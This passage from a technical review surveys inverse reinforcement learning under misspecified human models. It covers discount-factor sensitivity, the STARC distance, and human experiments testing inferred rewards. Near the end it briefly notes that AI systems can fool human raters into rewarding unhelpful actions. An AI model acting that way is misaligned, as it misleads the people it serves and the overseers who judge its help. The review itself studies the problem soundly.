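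In the last test, ten people played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' combined play. The observer's model followed this policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small remaining mistake in the model could cause a large error.

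This is encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. Mixing in more of the true policy always brings a model closer to the truth, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias may add the wrong one. The observer also had to infer only one number in each test, which left little room for the ambiguity that arises when every situation has its own unknown reward.

### Which mistakes leave the preferences intact

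Skalse and Abate allow for that ambiguity in their 2023 paper. In the notation of the previous section, an observer uses the model f to infer R̂ from unlimited data on a person who actually follows g. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every R̂ the observer could infer is equivalent to the true R. Equivalence can be weak, meaning that the same policies are optimal under both reward functions, or strong, meaning that both rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, and that the person never does anything f treats as impossible.

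With this definition, they worked out exactly which mistakes each standard model tolerates:

| Observer's model | The optimal policies survive if | The full ranking survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | Never, apart from trivial cases |
| Noisy rationality | Every action is possible and the best action is always the most likely | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition is known | Only the entropy weight α is wrong |

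The optimality model is so fragile because it treats every mistake as one of the best actions. Even when the person is optimal, their behavior doesn't show how they rank the other options.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality can identify the best option under much weaker conditions. Suppose A is worth 3 to a person, B is worth 2 and C is worth nothing, and the person picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. No value of β would produce these choices, but the observer still correctly infers that A is best because A is the most common choice. With β = 1, the observer also infers that A is better than C by 0.51 and than B by 0.92, so if A were unavailable, an assistant using these estimates would wrongly bring C instead of B.

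Systematic errors often violate even the weaker condition. The commuter who imagined a queue at café B went to A 80% of the time, although B was better. Someone who follows maximum causal entropy can violate it too. In the earlier example of two streets home, one of which forks into two lanes, suppose the direct street is better by 0.1. With an entropy weight of 1, the person still takes the forking street 64% of the time, because it leaves them another choice. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 concludes that the forking street is better by 0.59.

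### Why the discount factor has to be exact

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

The reason is potential shaping, in which a bonus for reaching a place and a penalty for leaving it cancel out. They cancel only at one particular discount factor. Skalse and Abate explain this with an environment of three states, where someone can go straight to the last state or pass through the middle one. Suppose a commuter can likewise go straight home or stop at a kiosk on the way. The commuter's discount factor is 0.90, and the observer assumes 0.91. From how often the commuter stops, the observer correctly works out that the detour is worth 1 less than going straight home. It then has to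 find rewards for reaching and leaving the kiosk that add up to −1 after discounting. Both of these pairs fit:

| Reward for reaching the kiosk | Reward for leaving it | Detour's value at 0.91 | Detour's value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 181 | −200 | −1 | 1 |

If the observer settles on the second pair, it is wrong about the commuter, because these rewards make the detour the better choice at the commuter's real discount factor. A more accurate assumed factor doesn't remove the problem. If the observer assumed 0.901, rewards of 1,801 and −2,000 would have the same effect.

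Wrong beliefs about the environment cause similar problems. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent walks on slippery ground, where a step to the right goes straight one time in three and diagonally right otherwise. One reward function gives 1 for every move to the right. Another gives -1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both, so they lead to the same behavior. On dry ground, the first favors going right and the second favors going left. An observer who wrongly believes the ground is dry might therefore infer the opposite of what the agent would want on dry ground.

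### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

These results only distinguish between equivalent and not equivalent, so a trivial error counts the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate pointed this out themselves, and in 2024 they repeated the analysis with a measure of distance called STARC. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Replace each reward function by the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. This removes the differences that don't affect behavior.
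2. Rescale each result to length 1, so that doubling all rewards makes no difference.
3. Take half the distance between the two.

The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. When a person repeatedly chooses among the same options, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. The table compares STARC with the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use:

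| Rewards for A, B and C | Compared with | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 1,134 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.0008 | 1 |

The squared distance is very large for the first pair, which expresses identical preferences, and tiny for the last pair, which expresses opposite ones. An advantage of STARC is that it puts an upper bound on how much an assistant can lose by acting on the wrong reward function, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

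Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor or a wrong picture of the world can put the inferred reward function at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, however small the mistake. The result for the discount factor has three conditions:

- The behavioral model has to be unaffected by potential shaping, as all three standard models are.
- Actions must make some difference to what happens next.
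- The observer must allow every possible reward function.

Their formula puts unrelated reward functions about 0.71 apart, although they describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated ones. Swapping the second and third of three evenly spaced options, as in the table, gives a distance of 0.5, which is still a serious error.

A third theorem shows that a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Suppose β is 1 and a person values A by 0.02 more than B, so they pick A 50.5% of the time. If the observer estimates 49.5% instead, it will infer that the person prefers B, at a STARC distance of 1 from the truth. The theorem applies to every behavioral model in which small changes in the rewards cause small changes in behavior. Excluding reward functions below a certain size doesn't help, because a reward function can reach that size mostly through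 bonuses and penalties that cancel out.

If an assistant brings B instead of A, this person loses only 0.02 units, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. This is the worst possible error under STARC because 0.02 units is the most the person can lose in the example. The error would matter more if the observer compared this preference with others or used the rewards elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate analyze ambiguity and misspecification together and show that much of the problem exists even without misspecification. When the observer's model is exactly right, the inferred rewards can still be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true ones if they are used with a different discount factor γ or in an environment that works differently, because the person's behavior was consistent with both. An observer who is mistaken about γ or the environment is, in effect, already using the rewards in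 the wrong setting.

### How both can be right

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the rewards | Distance between parameters | Change in how policies rank |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over possible recordings | Every reward function the person might have |
| Reward functions that fit unlimited data | One | Usually many |

The last difference matters most in the kiosk example. Suppose the observer knows every reward except the size of one that arrives after three steps. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when it is really 0.90, it underestimates that reward by about 3%. The observer has only one number to adjust, so it cannot add a large bonus and a large penalty that cancel out. The same mistake can reverse the commuter's preferences only when the rewards for reaching and leaving the kiosk are both unknown and can be arbitrarily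 large.

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits, which is rarely true in practice, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Both criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues list the same points as limitations. They also warn that someone who relies on their guarantee when log-concavity fails could get a disastrously wrong answer without noticing. But they measured the distance between parameters because people infer rewards to use them in new environments, some of which will magnify even a tiny error. Nobody can put a limit on the loss in a new environment without knowing what that environment is.

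Skalse and Abate's results also describe the worst case. A model counts as not robust if the inference fails for a single reward function, even if it succeeds for nearly all others. Most methods would not choose rewards of 181 and −200 when −1 and 0 fit equally well, and a prior that favors small rewards, like the one Ramachandran and Amir suggested, would make the extreme pair very unlikely. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions this way could remove some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still included.

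Small errors in the model of the person are therefore most worrying when the observer fits a separate reward to every state and action, and least worrying when the observer fits a few weights on features it has good reason to believe in. The second approach depends on the observer having listed the right features.

### When a wrong β is harmless

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards. They imply that under these assumptions a wrong β does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues, however, found that a wrong β can do a lot of harm.

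This fails if the observer can't rescale the rewards, as in the earlier example where one choice of B outweighed nine choices of A. Even if that observer had considered preferences of every size, its prior would still have influenced its estimate of the size after only ten choices.

The theorems allow β to depend on the person's reward function, but β has to be the same in every situation. Someone who gets careless late at night violates this condition, as does someone who is careful when comparing routes but clumsy when demonstrating them. For either person, an observer who assumes a single β will still identify the better option within each choice, but will misjudge the relative strength of the preferences.

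### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has brought the two lines closer together, mostly by replacing the worst case with an average or by limiting the rewards.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that an assistant can't always choose a policy by preparing for the worst reward function that fits the behavior. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, every policy can be infinitely bad by this standard, so the assistant has no reason to prefer one. The paper instead uses the average of a limited set of reward functions that fit.

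*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the inferred rewards unique by fixing part of the rewards in advance. Their average error then has an upper limit with two parts, one for errors in estimating the person's policy and one for errors in estimating the values of actions. The first part is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and by factors that grow if the data cover the relevant situations poorly. The limit that Hong and colleagues give for wrong beliefs contains the square of this number, 10,000, but it concerns a different kind of mistake. A researcher can estimate a person's policy well and still have a wrong model of why the person acts that way.

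*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an observer who learns rewards from comparisons between recorded stretches of behavior, but can't see the full state of the world and must estimate it with an imperfect model. The bias in the learned rewards shrinks with the square root of the error in these estimates, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter. Like the guarantee of Hong and colleagues, the proof relies on there being a single best answer, with the fit getting steadily worse on either side of it.

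Villin and colleagues come closest to combining the strengths of both lines. Their guarantee, described earlier, limits the reward an assistant would lose in a new environment after watching the person in several others. It also covers people who behave as if they had a reward function slightly different from their true one. In that case, the assistant loses an additional amount proportional to the reward the person loses through their own mistakes, and more data cannot remove this loss. An assistant that relies on the inferred rewards will therefore do about as well as the person, which is a much more useful guarantee than a limit on the distance between parameters.

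If the observer is wrong only about how random the person is, this extra loss grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error causes a quarter of the extra loss that a 20% error does. A wrong β matters here, unlike in the finding that it is harmless, because this loss includes the value of randomness itself, as in maximum causal entropy. Doubling all the rewards therefore changes the best policy by making randomness relatively less valuable.

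However, the guarantee covers only very small mistakes. In a ten-step task where features are no larger than 1 and the observer assumes a rationality parameter of 1, it applies only if the reward function that explains the person's behavior is within 1/110 of the true one. If the true weights have length 1, the theorem doesn't cover a mismatch in randomness of more than about 1%.

The same reward function must also explain the person's behavior in every available environment, which excludes many of the biases in the previous sections. For example, a dislike of café B explains what the commuter with the false belief about B does on every ordinary morning, but not what the commuter does once a sign shows that B has no queue.

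*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle when the behavioral model is wrong. It proposes replacing that model with a system trained to infer rewards directly from behavior, using behavior collected on tasks with known rewards. The theorems about misspecified models then don't apply directly, but the observer has to assume that people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue the goals in the training tasks.

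## Testing the inferred goals on real people

Theorems describe what follows if a model of a person is nearly right, but only data from people can show whether it is. Testing this is hard because nobody can look up what a person really wanted and compare it with the inferred reward function. A good fit doesn't show that the model is right either, since a reward function can be found to fit any behavior. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, give the example of a cost that only measures the distance from the movement the person made.

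Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks:

| Check | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recover known wants from simulated people | The method works if its assumptions hold | Whether they hold for real people |
| Reproduce features of behavior that the fit didn't use | The model captures more than the observer tuned it to capture | Whether different wants would produce the same features |
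| Compare models on held-out data | Which of these models predicts best | Whether the best one has the wants right |
| Predict behavior in a changed task | The wants and limits carry over together | Whether two errors cancel out in both tasks |
| Help the person in a way the person endorses | The inference is useful | Whether the inferred wants made the difference |

### Simulated people who break the assumptions

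Most of the simulations described so far were recovery tests on simulated people who behaved exactly as the method assumed. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to work on real people.

Simulating some people who fit the model and some who don't is more informative. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Some of the simulated users weighed each outcome by its real probability. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people overweight unlikely events and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. One observer assumed the first kind of user, while the other also fitted the distortions of the second kind.

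For the users who distorted probabilities, the simpler observer kept choosing worse actions even with more data. If a user treats a 1% chance of a collision as if it were 5%, an observer who assumes they treat it as 1% will conclude that they mind collisions five times as much as they do. For the users who didn't distort probabilities, the richer observer did worse, because it had to estimate more numbers from the same comparisons. Only data from people can show whether the richer model is worth using, and Tung and colleagues leave that test for future work.

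### Giving people a goal

Experimenters can come closer to knowing people's true goals by telling them what to aim for, as in the Lunar Lander tests. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had six people steer a virtual ball toward the center of a target line. The ball took one second to reach the line, while random forces pushed it sideways. Participants pushed back by moving a hand left or right. Each trial had two penalties, one for the square of the force they used, added up over the trial, and one for the square of the ball's final distance from the center. The screen displayed both penalties, and the instructions were to keep the average total as low as possible.

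The experiment used two levels of noise and two penalties for force, with 300 test trials for each combination. The noise had a fixed size at each level, so someone who only wanted the lowest average total penalty should have corrected a given deviation equally strongly at both. But five of the six people corrected significantly more strongly under high noise when the penalty for force was low, and four did when it was high. Force also made up a larger share of their total penalty.

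Nagengast and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. The participants disliked variable scores as well as bad ones, so they accepted a sure penalty for force to avoid an uncertain penalty for error.

A simplified version with a single correction shows how this could mislead an observer. Suppose the ball is 15 units off course and the person corrects by u. Random noise ε with variance σ² then moves the ball again. The points lost are

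$$J = r u^2 + (15 - u + \varepsilon)^2$$

where r is the price of force. With r = 1, the average of J is lowest at u = 7.5, whatever the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the variance of J is

$$4\sigma^2(15-u)^2 + 2\sigma^4$$

Suppose the person minimizes the average plus a quarter of this variance. Their best correction is then

$$u = \frac{15\,(1+\sigma^2)}{r + 1 + \sigma^2}$$

The correction u is 10 units when σ² is 1 and 12 units when σ² is 3. A risk-neutral observer who doesn't know r would solve u = 15/(1 + r) and get r = 0.5 in the first case and r = 0.25 in the second. This observer would underestimate how much the person minds effort and conclude that noise makes them mind it even less. Data from a single condition would not reveal the error. In the real experiment, people also corrected more strongly when the penalty on force was lower, so an observer could easily confuse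 that effect with the effect of noise.

Nagengast and colleagues estimated each person's risk aversion separately at the two penalties for using force, and the estimates agreed for five of the six people. In their simulation, a risk-neutral person with noisy senses and slow reactions did not correct noticeably more strongly when noise rose. Calling the behavior "risk aversion" still assumes that people mind losing points in proportion to the number lost, since someone who minds losing 20 points more than twice as much as losing 10 would behave similarly.

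People may also care about things the experimenter never mentioned. In a user study for *CRED* (2026), researchers told participants which behavior to prefer, such as a robot arm not passing over electronics, and asked them to choose between pairs of movements. The inferred rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the assigned ones, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. But in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of movements with each movement's score shown above it. The researchers had offered the score only as a tiebreaker, and in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy. An observer who treated the score as the volunteers' whole goal would have counted their preference for graceful movement as a mistake.

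### Routes that resemble each other

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) used a control group to measure such unstated preferences. The study was designed to test a weakness of noisy rationality when an observer applies it to whole routes, as roboticists often do. If one route passes an obstacle on the left, three similar ones pass it on the right, and all four are equally good, noisy rationality applied this way predicts that only a quarter of people go left. Maximum causal entropy has the same tendency, as in the example of the street that forks into two lanes.

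Their alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each route by how many similar routes there are:

$$P(\xi) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here ξ is a route, R its reward, and s the similarity between two routes. Three nearly identical routes then share the weight of a single route.

Forty people in the control group chose between one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had two more routes on the right. Based on the control group's choices, noisy rationality predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. This favors LESS, but with 37 people the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and both predictions depend on a control group of only 40. The true share could well lie between the two predictions.

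The evidence that LESS also improves the inferred rewards is weaker. In simulations, LESS and noisy rationality each inferred rewards better when the simulated people behaved as that model assumes. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example away from a laptop. They didn't know the people's true rewards, so they measured how much the inferred rewards changed when the observer drew a different random sample of alternative movements. From a single demonstration in the laptop task, inferences with LESS were more stable when the samples were small. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, inferences with noisy rationality were more stable. Neither result shows which model was more accurate, because an inference can be stable and still be wrong.

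### Predicting the next action or the whole performance

Testing on held-out data can rank two models that both fit well, but the margins are often narrow, as they were for fitted thinking budgets. The ranking can also depend on what the models predict. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses from a blueprint in the video game Minecraft, and tested eight models of how they built. The table shows three of the models. Prediction error is cross-entropy for people building alone, and lower is better.

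| Model | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize reward, close to noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-maximizing model was much too efficient and predicted people's actions very badly. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but when it built a house by itself, its small errors accumulated and it finished only about half as much as people did. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the whole performance far more realistic. Testing only on held-out actions would therefore have favored the imitation model.

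A separate measurement of one of the inferred quantities is better evidence than either comparison. The study of people tracking a blurry target included one of their eyesight, but such measurements of what people want are rare.

### Changing the task

If an inferred goal describes what a person wants, it should still apply when the task changes. Berniker and colleagues tested this with eight people who pushed and pulled a handle to guide a virtual mass across a screen. Landing on the target earned 100 points, and the reward fell with the square of the error. In the plain setting, the mass responded only to the person's force. In the cliff setting, a strong force pulled the mass down whenever it dropped below the middle of the screen, which served as the cliff's edge. Two more settings added random disturbances to the cliff setting, small in one and large in the other.

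The rewards never changed, so a stable dislike of effort should have predicted behavior in all four settings. Berniker and colleagues fixed the penalty for missing at its real value and fitted seven other numbers to each person's movements in the plain setting. They then used the same numbers, unchanged, to predict movements in the other three settings. For each person, they also compared four features with the model: the mass's highest and average positions and the strongest force in each direction.

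| Setting | Correlation between real and predicted positions | Features that differed significantly, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (used for fitting) | 0.97 | 19 |
| Cliff | 0.94 | 25 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 0.88 | 29 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 0.95 | 27 |

The model correctly predicted that people would stay further from the cliff and use more force as the disturbances grew, but it got the amounts wrong. With small disturbances, it predicted a peak height of 8.9 cm when the real average was 7.0 cm, and a strongest downward push of 39 newtons when the real average was 50.

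Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out a constant dislike of effort. People may have needed more practice, the quadratic cost may have had the wrong form, or people may use different costs in different settings. The last explanation is hard to test because the model already failed 19 comparisons in the setting it was fitted to, as the first row of the table shows. That row also shows why a high correlation is weak support for a cost function, since the start and the target largely fix the path, as they do in reaches between two points.

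Few cost functions have been tested even this much. The shared reaching cost of Mehrdad and colleagues, for example, has been tested only on reaches from the bar experiment, and they name reaching in three dimensions as the next step.

Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks with Different Noise Levels?*, asked whether people's dislike of error follows the same pattern for large errors as for small ones. They had 24 people follow a moving line with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from their forearm muscles. These signals are noisy, so typical errors were around 1 cm, compared with 0.025 cm in Körding and Wolpert's pointing experiment. Sensinger and colleagues used the same method, shifting the cursor by random amounts drawn from a lopsided distribution.

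Two formulas for the penalty had fitted the earlier data well. One is a power of the error, and the other is an upside-down bell curve, which rises as the error grows and then levels off.

| Formula | What the researchers fitted | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the error | Exponent | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Upside-down bell curve | Width | 2.03 cm | 17.3 cm |

Both formulas also fitted the new data, but only the exponent stayed about the same. The width rose from 2.03 cm to 17.3 cm. At the first width, the penalty for a 12 cm error is barely larger than for a 6 cm error, while at the second it is 3.7 times as large. An observer who had taken the first width as a fact about what people care about would have wrongly predicted that they hardly distinguish between large errors.

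The power formula passed an easier test, because an exponent has no unit and would stay the same even if people minded every error a tenth as much in the noisier task. So the experiment supports the claim that the cost of error has the same shape across tasks, but not that people give error the same weight relative to effort. Sensinger and colleagues also assumed that people minimize their average cost, but acknowledged that people may become more risk-averse when noise increases, as Nagengast and colleagues had found.

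### Helping people

A model of a person's limits can also be judged by whether it makes an assistant more useful. An early test, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), compared noisy rationality with cumulative prospect theory. The researchers first asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and driving on was better on average. With two options, noisy rationality can never give the worse one a probability above 50%, so it couldn't match these choices. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the better option and the two models did about equally well.

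They then had ten people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that modeled people as noisily rational predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the robot that used prospect theory, people finished sooner and the arm moved a shorter distance. They considered this robot more efficient, but their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

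This is good evidence that better predictions can make a robot less of a nuisance. It is weaker evidence that a robot can infer what people want, because this one already knew the points and probabilities. Preferring a certain 20 points to a gamble worth 21 on average is also hardly a mistake. An observer who simply gave the stable tower a higher reward would have predicted the same choices.

With the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, prospect theory doesn't predict the stable tower either. It gives the stable tower a value of 14.0 and the unstable one 15.7. The robot had to learn other parameter values from data, and Kwon and colleagues warn that the additional parameters can cause overfitting when data are scarce. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk is unknown. It coordinated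 better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, but this was shown only in simulations.

Two newer studies tested assistants on people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant using their model of the player, which combines imitation and planning. The assistant couldn't see the blueprint and had to infer what to build from the player's actions. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The two AI assistants were trained by entirely different methods, so the study can't show how much the player model contributed. Laidlaw and colleagues compared different player models as training partners only in simulation, where the combined ones seemed to produce the best assistants.

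*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, November 2026) reports a study of 114 people who monitored four drones and clicked on readings that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most or only a few of the coming problems. One voice assistant announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other used a model of what the person already knew. If the person expected trouble with drone 3's battery, this assistant could just say "battery low" and use the time saved to announce a problem the person didn't expect.

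| | Assistant with a model of the person's knowledge | Assistant without one |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| After a thorough briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| After a sparse briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Scenes in which people rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The difference after a thorough briefing could be chance, but the others were statistically significant. The assistant with the richer model clearly gave different and better help. The study doesn't isolate the reason, because the assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when. The first mentioned 94% of the problems the briefing had left out, and the second mentioned only 38%. An assistant that chose the same problems but always named them in full would be a useful comparison. Das and colleagues also found that people's beliefs after each scene were no more accurate with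 the first assistant, even though its help was better in the moment. Because the task set the goal, the results concern what people knew, not what they wanted.

When an assistant acts on inferred wants, the person's approval can be a misleading sign of whether it helped. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people who rate AI systems can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful actions. Someone may also thank an assistant for the treat at the kiosk and regret it at home. It therefore helps to ask people beforehand what kind of help they want, and to ask again after they have lived with the result.

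### Warning signs

An observer has reason to distrust the inferred goals if:

- The weights shift between tasks or noise levels although the person's reasons for acting haven't changed.
- The reward function explains every mistake as intended, so that a chess novice appears to want to lose pieces.
- Very different wants fit almost as well, or a new run of the same method gives a different answer.
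- The model matches the average path but misses the forces, the timing or the scatter.
- The inferred limits disagree with a separate measurement, such as an eye test.
- The answer depends heavily on which alternatives the observer happened to list.
- The richer model has only beaten simpler ones on simulated people who were built to match it.
- The person keeps undoing what the assistant does.
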